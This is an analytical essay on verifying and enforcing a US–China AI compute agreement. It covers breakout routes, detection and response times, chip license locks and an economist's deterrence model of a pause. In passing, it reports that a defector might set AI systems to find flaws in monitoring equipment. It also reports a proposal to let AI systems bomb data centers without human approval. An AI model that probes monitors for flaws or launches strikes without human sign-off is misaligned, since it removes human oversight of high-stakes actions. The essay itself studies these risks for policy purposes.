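Resuming one's own program is the easiest response to justify and the least likely to start a war, but it doesn't stop the defector. Preparation can make resuming faster, as the end of the INF Treaty shows. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the forbidden range sixteen days after leaving the treaty. It could do so because the treaty allowed research, and the Pentagon had announced such research in 2017. A rival in an AI agreement could likewise plan a training run in advance and keep its staff together, though the other side might regard that as hedging.

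A remote shutdown requires no attack. With the chip lock proposed for Plan A, its speed would depend on how long each license lasts. If licenses last 30 days and expire on different dates, half the accelerators would stop within about 15 days and the rest within 30. With daily licenses, all of them would stop within a day, but a failure of the licensing system would stop them just as quickly.

Cyber sabotage is quick only after the attacker has spent a long time getting access. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, took years to develop. A rival could study the declared data centers for as long as the agreement lasted, but it would know much less about the network in a newly built tunnel. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing such cyberattacks a fairly manageable technical problem, but they call setting thresholds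 for their use a "wicked" one. Sabotage can be mild, such as spoiling a training run, but it isn't necessarily safe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

A missile strike is the fastest response once ordered. A cruise missile covers 1,500 kilometers in under two hours, and the bombers that attacked Fordow flew there from Missouri in about 18 hours. Decisions can also be fast. In April 2017, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of a chemical attack launched from there. But American destroyers were already in the Mediterranean, the target was well known, and Syria could do little to retaliate. China is far less able to strike a data center in Texas with conventional weapons, so it might first need time to build suitable ones.

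A rival could respond in stages. It could let chip licenses lapse on the first day, restart its own program in the first week, and use missiles only if the racks reach a tunnel. Responding this way makes an early mistake less harmful and may make leaders more willing to start responding.

### How fast a prepared rival could be

The next table combines the historical cases with these lead times. It starts when a rival has evidence strong enough to justify demanding an explanation. A "prepared" rival has inspectors who can enter a suspicious site, a treaty that defines the violation, and ready plans and forces. The estimates are judgments and assume that each stage begins only after the previous one ends.

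| Stage | Prepared rival | Unprepared rival |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 2 to 7 days | 1 to 6 months |
| Legal judgment | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 12 months |
| Decision | 2 to 7 days | 1 to 12 months |
| Action | Under 1 day to 7 days | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Total | About 1 to 3½ weeks | 3½ to 33 months |

The times in the prepared column are close to what the United States achieved in 1962, in the confrontation over Cuba, which was probably the best planned for and most urgent of the five. Governments under less pressure should expect times between those in the two columns. The decision is the hardest stage to shorten by preparation, because a president can always reconsider a plan approved years earlier or inherited from a predecessor.

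### Automatic and pre-authorized responses

A government could try to respond faster by deciding in advance what to do. In a pre-authorized response, leaders agree beforehand what commanders or officials may do if certain evidence appears, but a person still checks the evidence. In an automatic response, a machine acts when set conditions are met. The chip lock is close to automatic, because the accelerators stop unless someone renews their licenses.

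Either arrangement would strengthen deterrence, because a defector could no longer count on its rival to hesitate. The Soviet Union built such a system for nuclear war, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, that could transmit launch orders even if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to carry out the last step. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials discuss why Russia has more use for automated nuclear command than the United States does.

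The danger of acting quickly is that the alarm may be false. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the warning was an error, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles. The warning was probably triggered by sunlight on clouds, which looked like rocket exhaust to the satellites' sensors. According to a Cold War text on strategy quoted on the blog Isegoria, a force that can react within 15 minutes may deter very well, but it leaves its owner with an awful choice whenever a warning is uncertain.

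A nuclear power with well-protected missiles can wait until the warning is clearer. A party to a vulnerability agreement can't gain the same freedom by protecting its own forces, because its rival is about to move the compute it would target into a mountain, out of reach. It can safely wait only if breakout is slow.

A rough calculation shows how often monitoring could go wrong. Suppose there are 100 declared data centers, and at each one the monitoring system wrongly reports missing accelerators for one day every ten years. That makes ten false alarms a year. If the response requires two independent systems to report the same site on the same day, the expected number of false alarms falls to

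100 × 365 × (1/3,650)² = 0.0027 a year,

or one in about 365 years. But the systems are unlikely to be fully independent, because a power failure can darken the cameras and stop the meters together. If even one alarm in ten has such a common cause, the number goes back up to about one a year. An attacker could also create a false alarm deliberately.

One false alarm a year would be tolerable if the automatic response only delayed the next chip license by a few days, but not if it were a missile strike. Automatic responses therefore suit reversible measures, and people should confirm the evidence before any physical attack.

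The American and Chinese governments seem to agree that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI. After the leaders met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both wanted this and opposed autonomous systems for "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. An automatic missile strike would probably violate it, at least if AI chose when to launch. A license that expires on a fixed date is hardly an AI decision, but a country whose data centers had just shut down might still call it an act of war.

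### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to ask each other about AI emergencies. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The American government calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese foreign ministry refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

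In November the channel still appeared to be unfinished. Bessent said the countries "are establishing" it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Officials had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

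Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before an incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerts, and probably technical staff to handle them. He expects a typical alert to concern an AI agent that has broken into computers in the other country.

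These arrangements fall far short of a treaty on compute. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that they have no verification or enforcement and don't limit either side's AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. The channel could still become a model for one that handles suspected violations.

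Consultation would save time whenever a suspicious event had an innocent cause. A fire at a data center might look like a mass removal of racks. A phone call and an invitation to inspect could settle the matter in a day, while satellites and informants might take weeks. Fast communication also helps during a confrontation. In October 1962 American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the two governments installed their hotline the following year. AI could make fast communication more urgent. American and Chinese experts warn in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants a separate military hotline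 for such incidents.

A defector, however, would use consultation to stall. It could ask for the evidence, offer a visit next month and then dispute who may attend, while its engineers kept installing racks. The Soviet government defended its radar this way for six years, partly in the same commission that had dealt with the shelters over American missile silos.

A time limit would prevent most of the stalling. If a treaty gave the accused party three days to explain and to admit inspectors, consultation could delay the rival by at most three days, or not at all if it moved its forces and drafted its orders in the meantime. Refusing would itself violate the treaty, so confirming a violation and judging it legally would both take less time. Inspectors who found an empty cavern could settle the matter before either government spoke publicly.

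The rule would also have to cover a party that doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. In a dispute over missing accelerators, the rival would have to treat silence after the third day as a refusal, or the defector could gain weeks by not answering.

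## Comparing breakout time with response time

A rival with plans and inspectors in place would probably have time to stop a defector that must excavate a new site, but would have almost no chance of stopping one that copies its weights. For the routes in between, the outcome depends mostly on how much the defector has prepared and whether the rival can find the new site.

### The routes side by side

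The table combines the earlier estimates. The first three routes are for 100,000 accelerators, and the dispersal route is for 50 sites of 20 megawatts each. The last step is a subtraction:

margin = breakout time − time before the first visible act − detection − response.

A positive margin means the rival can act before the breakout is complete. The margins use the middle estimate of each unprepared breakout time and assume a prepared rival. "Weak" marks inputs that rest mostly on guesses.

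| | Surface building | Existing mine | New excavation | 50 small sites | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, unprepared | 10 months (4 to 30) | 12 months (6 to 30) | 24 months (15 to 48) | 12 months (6 to 30) | Minutes to days |
| First visible act | Power and cooling work | Work at the entrances | Access road and broken rock | Power and cooling work | Perhaps none |
| Time before it (weak) | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | Does not apply |
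| Detection (weak) | 3 to 7 months | 4 to 14 months | 3 to 7 months | 1 to 3 months for the first site, over 6 years for 40 | Probably never |
| Response | 1 to 3½ weeks | 1 to 3½ weeks | 1 to 3½ weeks | 1 to 3½ weeks per site found | Too late |
| Margin, unprepared | 1 to 6 months | −4 to 7 months | 13 to 18 months | 7 to 10 months for the first site, over 5 years short for 40 | None |
| Breakout, prepared | 5 to 8 weeks | 5 to 8 weeks | 5 to 8 weeks | 2 to 4 months | Minutes to days |
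| Margin, prepared | ½ to 6 weeks | ½ to 6 weeks | ½ to 6 weeks | 4 to 15 weeks | None |

A prepared defector already has finished data halls, so its first visible act is shutting down racks at a declared site. The last row is based on the assumptions that organizing takes one week before the shutdown and that live monitoring detects the shutdown within hours.

The margin for a surface building is less comfortable than it looks. If the defector matches the low estimate of four months, there is no margin left. The detection times are also medians, so half of all searches would take longer. A better measure is the chance that the rival finds the site while it can still respond. If that chance is p each month and the rival has t months to look, it is

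1 − (1 − p)^t.

For the surface building, t is about 8 months, and the earlier guesses of 10 to 20 percent a month give a 58 to 84 percent chance. The chance is 41 to 81 percent for the existing mine and 88 to 99 percent for the new excavation. If the defector converts a building in four months, the chance falls to between 21 and 39 percent.

The positive margins for a prepared defector are useful mainly if the response doesn't require knowing where the racks went, such as letting chip licenses lapse, or if the rival already has the new hall on a watch list.

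All of this assumes that the rival has prepared too. An unprepared rival needs 3½ to 33 months to respond. A response time of 3½ months would use up most of the margin for a surface building, and 33 months would use up the margins for both a surface building and a new excavation.

### Gan's model of a pause

A government can attempt a breakout even if success is uncertain, and a risk of detection can be enough to deter it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much monitoring would make cheating not worth the risk. The model covers two countries that have agreed to pause AI development while continuing safety research.

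Either country might secretly keep improving its models. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If it cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as it gets closer. At first, 81 percent of that progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, but these run out as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to find the violation and restart its own program.

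Each country's outcome has a value:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these from assumed chances of catastrophe (10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances, 40 percent if both race), assumed development costs, and the assumption that controlling the outcome is worth four times as much as the rest of survival. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

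Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. A secret program that needs w months escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). If the other country finds it in time, both race, and the cheater gets 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

Rearranged, this says that the monitoring rate must be at least ξ/w, where

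ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Halving the response window w doubles the monitoring needed.

The cost of monitoring also sets an upper limit on its rate, m. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27m, so neither would accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries would rather race than bear the cost of enough monitoring.

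With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, even though a violation would go undetected for an average of 31 months. At that rate, a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, the countries would need ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the rate they would pay for. I would therefore treat Gan's threshold as a minimum for an agreement between calm, calculating governments. It might not deter a leader who overestimated the chance of success or expected to lose office anyway.

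### How compute growth uses up the time

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, which could give the leader false confidence.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed each month |
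|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The monitoring needed exceeds the limit of 0.0556 at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but each would find the monitoring too expensive. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

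Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. Between countries with equally good models, the window is zero if any lead counts as winning. If a breakout succeeds only after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

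This matters for Plan A because Forethought expects the plan to bring China close to the United States in compute and to give China the best published algorithms. Each step that makes the deal fairer to China would also tend to shorten the response window.

The model is too uncertain to justify dates as precise as month 18.9. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the model's final milestone first. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example for sabotage or coercion. The result also depends on the estimated risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader initially prefers waiting to joining a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and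 the agreement can't last beyond month 10.4.

### Using the formula for relocation

Gan models secret improvements in AI, but the formula can also illustrate the relocation of accelerators to a mountain if w is the breakout time minus the time needed to respond. The next table allows one month for the response and keeps Gan's values, which were not chosen with relocation in mind.

| Route | Response window | Findings needed each month | Within Gan's limit of 0.0556? |
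|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Near zero | No rate is high enough | No |
| Finished hall, about 6½ weeks | 2 weeks | About 0.8 | No |
| Surface building in 4 months | 3 months | 0.128 | No |
| Surface building in 10 months | 9 months | 0.043 | Yes |
| New excavation in 3 years | 35 months | 0.011 | Yes |

The three-year excavation time is an estimate by Larry Hall, who sells bunkers, and a government would probably dig faster. If excavation took 24 months, the window would be 23 months and the required rate would be 0.017, still far below the limit.

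Gan's single price for monitoring is probably misleading for the routes that fail, because some violations are much harder to find than others. Finding 0.8 violations a month is cheap and easy at a declared data center with live monitoring, but finding racks that have been moved elsewhere is still difficult.

The earlier guess of a 10 to 20 percent monthly chance of detection at unknown sites corresponds to a rate of 0.105 to 0.223 per month. Most of that range is above the 0.128 needed to deter a four-month conversion, so satellites and informants might be enough to deter even this fast route. Nobody has estimated what such a search would cost in Gan's units, so it is unknown whether the parties would pay for it.

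Such adjustments don't help when weights are copied. Even if copying took an hour and the rival could respond instantly, deterrence would require about 280 findings a month.

The model also assumes a mild punishment. A country caught cheating ends up in the race it would have faced with no agreement, which is close to the restoration that Fred Iklé considered too weak to deter a violator. If the rival also destroyed the defector's accelerators, leaving the defector with a value of 0 instead of 1, ξ would fall from 0.383 to ln(3.2/2.5), or 0.247, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 to 4.4 months. A harsher punishment thus makes up for some slow or unreliable detection, provided the rival would carry it out.

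### Would anyone destroy the compute?

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubts that it would. He is sympathetic to Plan A, but argues that mutually assured compute destruction could fail because detection or destruction is too slow, or because the injured country decides not to destroy the other side's compute.

His first concern is how fast a late sprint could be. In the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times as much compute makes AI research five times faster. Under that rule, a sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A prepared rival would take between one week and 3½ weeks to respond. The sprint would be shorter than the slowest response by mid-2032 and shorter than the fastest a year later.

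A reader of Forethought's article objects that more compute doesn't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week, the researchers have to wait a week, however many accelerators they own. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of research would fit into a day. It is less reassuring about 2033, because even a sprint twice as long as Davidson's two weeks would leave a rival only days to spare.

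Such a sprint would take place in the declared data centers, so the defector would not need to move any accelerators. Live monitoring should reveal it quickly, but Davidson thinks reliable monitoring is very hard when the other side is trying to defeat it. A defector might use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work, though he admits that inspectors would need similar research to find and fix the flaws.

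The defector could also copy its weights and research findings abroad throughout the sprint. If both countries then lost their data centers and had to rebuild, the defector would start with a better model.

Destroying the data centers could take too long as well. A defector that planned ahead could secretly disable the locks on its chips, then disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to protect the sites. A few days' delay might be enough for it to finish.

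Davidson worries most about the decision to attack. Plan A depends on China destroying American data centers even though it would lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, the United States holds back from attacking Russia because Russia would retaliate, and the same reasoning would lead China to leave American data centers alone. The economic loss would be certain and immediate, while the danger from superintelligence would still be debated, and a new president might not believe in it.

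The loss would also extend well beyond data centers. A defector that kept its chip factories could replace the lost accelerators, and one that kept its robots could quickly build more factories. Plan A therefore makes the factories and robots vulnerable to the rival too. Davidson says that carrying out the threat late in the deal would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against such destruction.

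Under Gan's values, the other country gets 1.0 if it restarts its program after discovering a breakout and 0.6 if it waits, so responding is worth 0.4. If it would also lose its own data centers by responding, and they were worth more than 0.4, it would do better to wait. That threshold is half the development costs of a full race, which are 0.8 in the same units. The calculation assumes that responding otherwise restores an even race, which overstates the value of responding if the defector has already saved a better model.

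### How the plan's authors answer

The AI Futures Project describes Davidson's criticism as constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which mostly rebuts Krier.

The plan's design addresses the worry about slow destruction better than the others. If the United States defected, it would have to defeat the chip codes and also protect its sites in Mongolia. Troops flown in to defend the sites might delay the Chinese army, but they would have trouble holding a landlocked position beside China for long.

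The agreed reserves also make the threat more believable than a threat to destroy everything, though less so for China, whose reserve would be much smaller.

None of this really answers Davidson's doubt about political will. Political will depends on leaders still believing, perhaps ten years after signing, that a fast sprint is worse than an economic collapse they cause themselves. The proposed design makes destruction physically easier, which might help a hesitant leader, but it doesn't reduce the economic loss.

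There is less disagreement about the growth of compute than one might expect. A commenter who worked on the AI Futures Project wrote in the discussion of its announcement that they prefer a version that heavily restricts compute and lets algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years. One reply rates this among about five plans that can compete with the published one. Another reply, speaking for the project, says that Plan S, a much stricter halt to AI development, might be better than Plan A.

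### What each remedy changes

The remedies affect different parts of the comparison. The effects in the table come from Gan's example or the earlier estimates.

| Remedy | What it changes | Size of the effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower compute growth | Keeps the response window from shrinking | Gan's 18.9 months could become almost five years | Better algorithms |
| Foreign siting | Lengthens relocation and speeds up an attack | Probably days to weeks | Copied weights, an unreliable host |
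| Resident inspectors | Shorten detection and confirmation | From as much as two months to days at a declared site | Hidden sites |
| Four months' notice | Gives others time to decide before an open exit | 4 months | Secret defection |
| Chip locks | Shorten action | To one license period at most | Unlocked chips, disabled locks |
| Matched safety research | Makes cheating less tempting | From 18.9 to 25.5 months | Physical breakout time stays the same |

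Slower compute growth may be the most effective remedy late in an agreement. In Gan's analysis, compute grows fourfold a year, whereas Forethought cites a projection of 1.3-fold to twofold growth a year for Plan A from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, compute would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of Gan's pause, which is nearly the length of Plan A's five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. This calculation ignores all other differences between the two cases and starts after the much faster growth of the early 2030s.

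Davidson would go further and first stop the construction of data centers and chip factories, letting capabilities grow slowly through better algorithms. He leans toward this because governments could easily allow more construction later but would find it very hard to demolish valuable data centers they had already built. A serious drawback is that better algorithms also help hidden projects. He also accepts that larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. Governments would therefore have to choose between allowing a faster sprint at the declared sites and making a hidden project easier to start.

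Putting accelerators abroad would make them harder to remove. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so the United States would probably have to fly its racks out. Moving 2,000 tonnes would take at least 26 flights by C-17, a large US Air Force transport plane, and more if the racks filled the hold before reaching the weight limit. The flights might take only a few days, but China would almost certainly notice them.

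The arrangement becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be near the United States and some near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Davidson points out that China and Europe could instead sprint together.

It also gives each country a weapon that it could use for other reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on accelerators than America's does. China might then gain by destroying both sides' compute, even if nobody had cheated. A government that expected this would have a reason to hide accelerators as insurance, which the treaty forbids.

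Resident inspectors cost less and have fewer dangerous side effects. In Gan's example, if a country needs one month to restart after a finding, the agreement can last until month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. Each week saved in responding adds roughly a month to the life of the agreement, so it is worth keeping inspectors near the declared sites and settling the legal questions in advance.

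But inspectors at declared sites can't search the rest of a country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are restricting AI research, and treats covert projects separately from declared organizations and declared chips. It ranks the methods in each group by informally comparing their costs and benefits. Treaty drafters would need to know how much such methods cost, because halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months in Gan's example, more than any other single change Gan tests in detail.

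Notice periods work only if the departing country honors them. Finke recommends four months for a race with an outside country, not for a member that moves its own accelerators. He also assumes that members can't reliably monitor how much compute others are adding. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

A vulnerability agreement's notice period should be long enough for a rival to decide what to do while the accelerators are still exposed. Four months would be ample for a prepared rival but would barely cover the fastest response by an unprepared one. The departing country would also have to leave its racks in place and keep admitting inspectors until the last day. Otherwise, it could announce its exit and move the racks during the notice period.

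Even with these rules, the country could spend the four months completing lawful preparations, so the parties should suspend the right to make them once anyone gives notice. They would also need to agree on who decides whether an exit is valid. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

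Unlike the other remedies, chip locks work wherever the accelerators are. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes controlling the movement of AI hardware from changing its design. If a treaty controls only movement, the rival has to search for any racks that disappear.

Locks also make the decision somewhat easier. A leader who must order an attack can delay it by doing nothing, but with an expiring license, doing nothing stops the defector, who can't continue unless the leader approves a new code. Davidson himself suggests a much more drastic way to overcome hesitation. As compute grows, he would consider letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval after a violation.

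The defector would presumably stop sending codes too, so both countries would still lose most of their computing. To reduce that loss, they could make the first response partial, for example by letting licenses lapse only for as many accelerators as the inspectors report missing. They could then shut down more if the racks weren't returned. This two-step response would be believable against a slow relocation, but a two-week sprint might not leave time for the second step.
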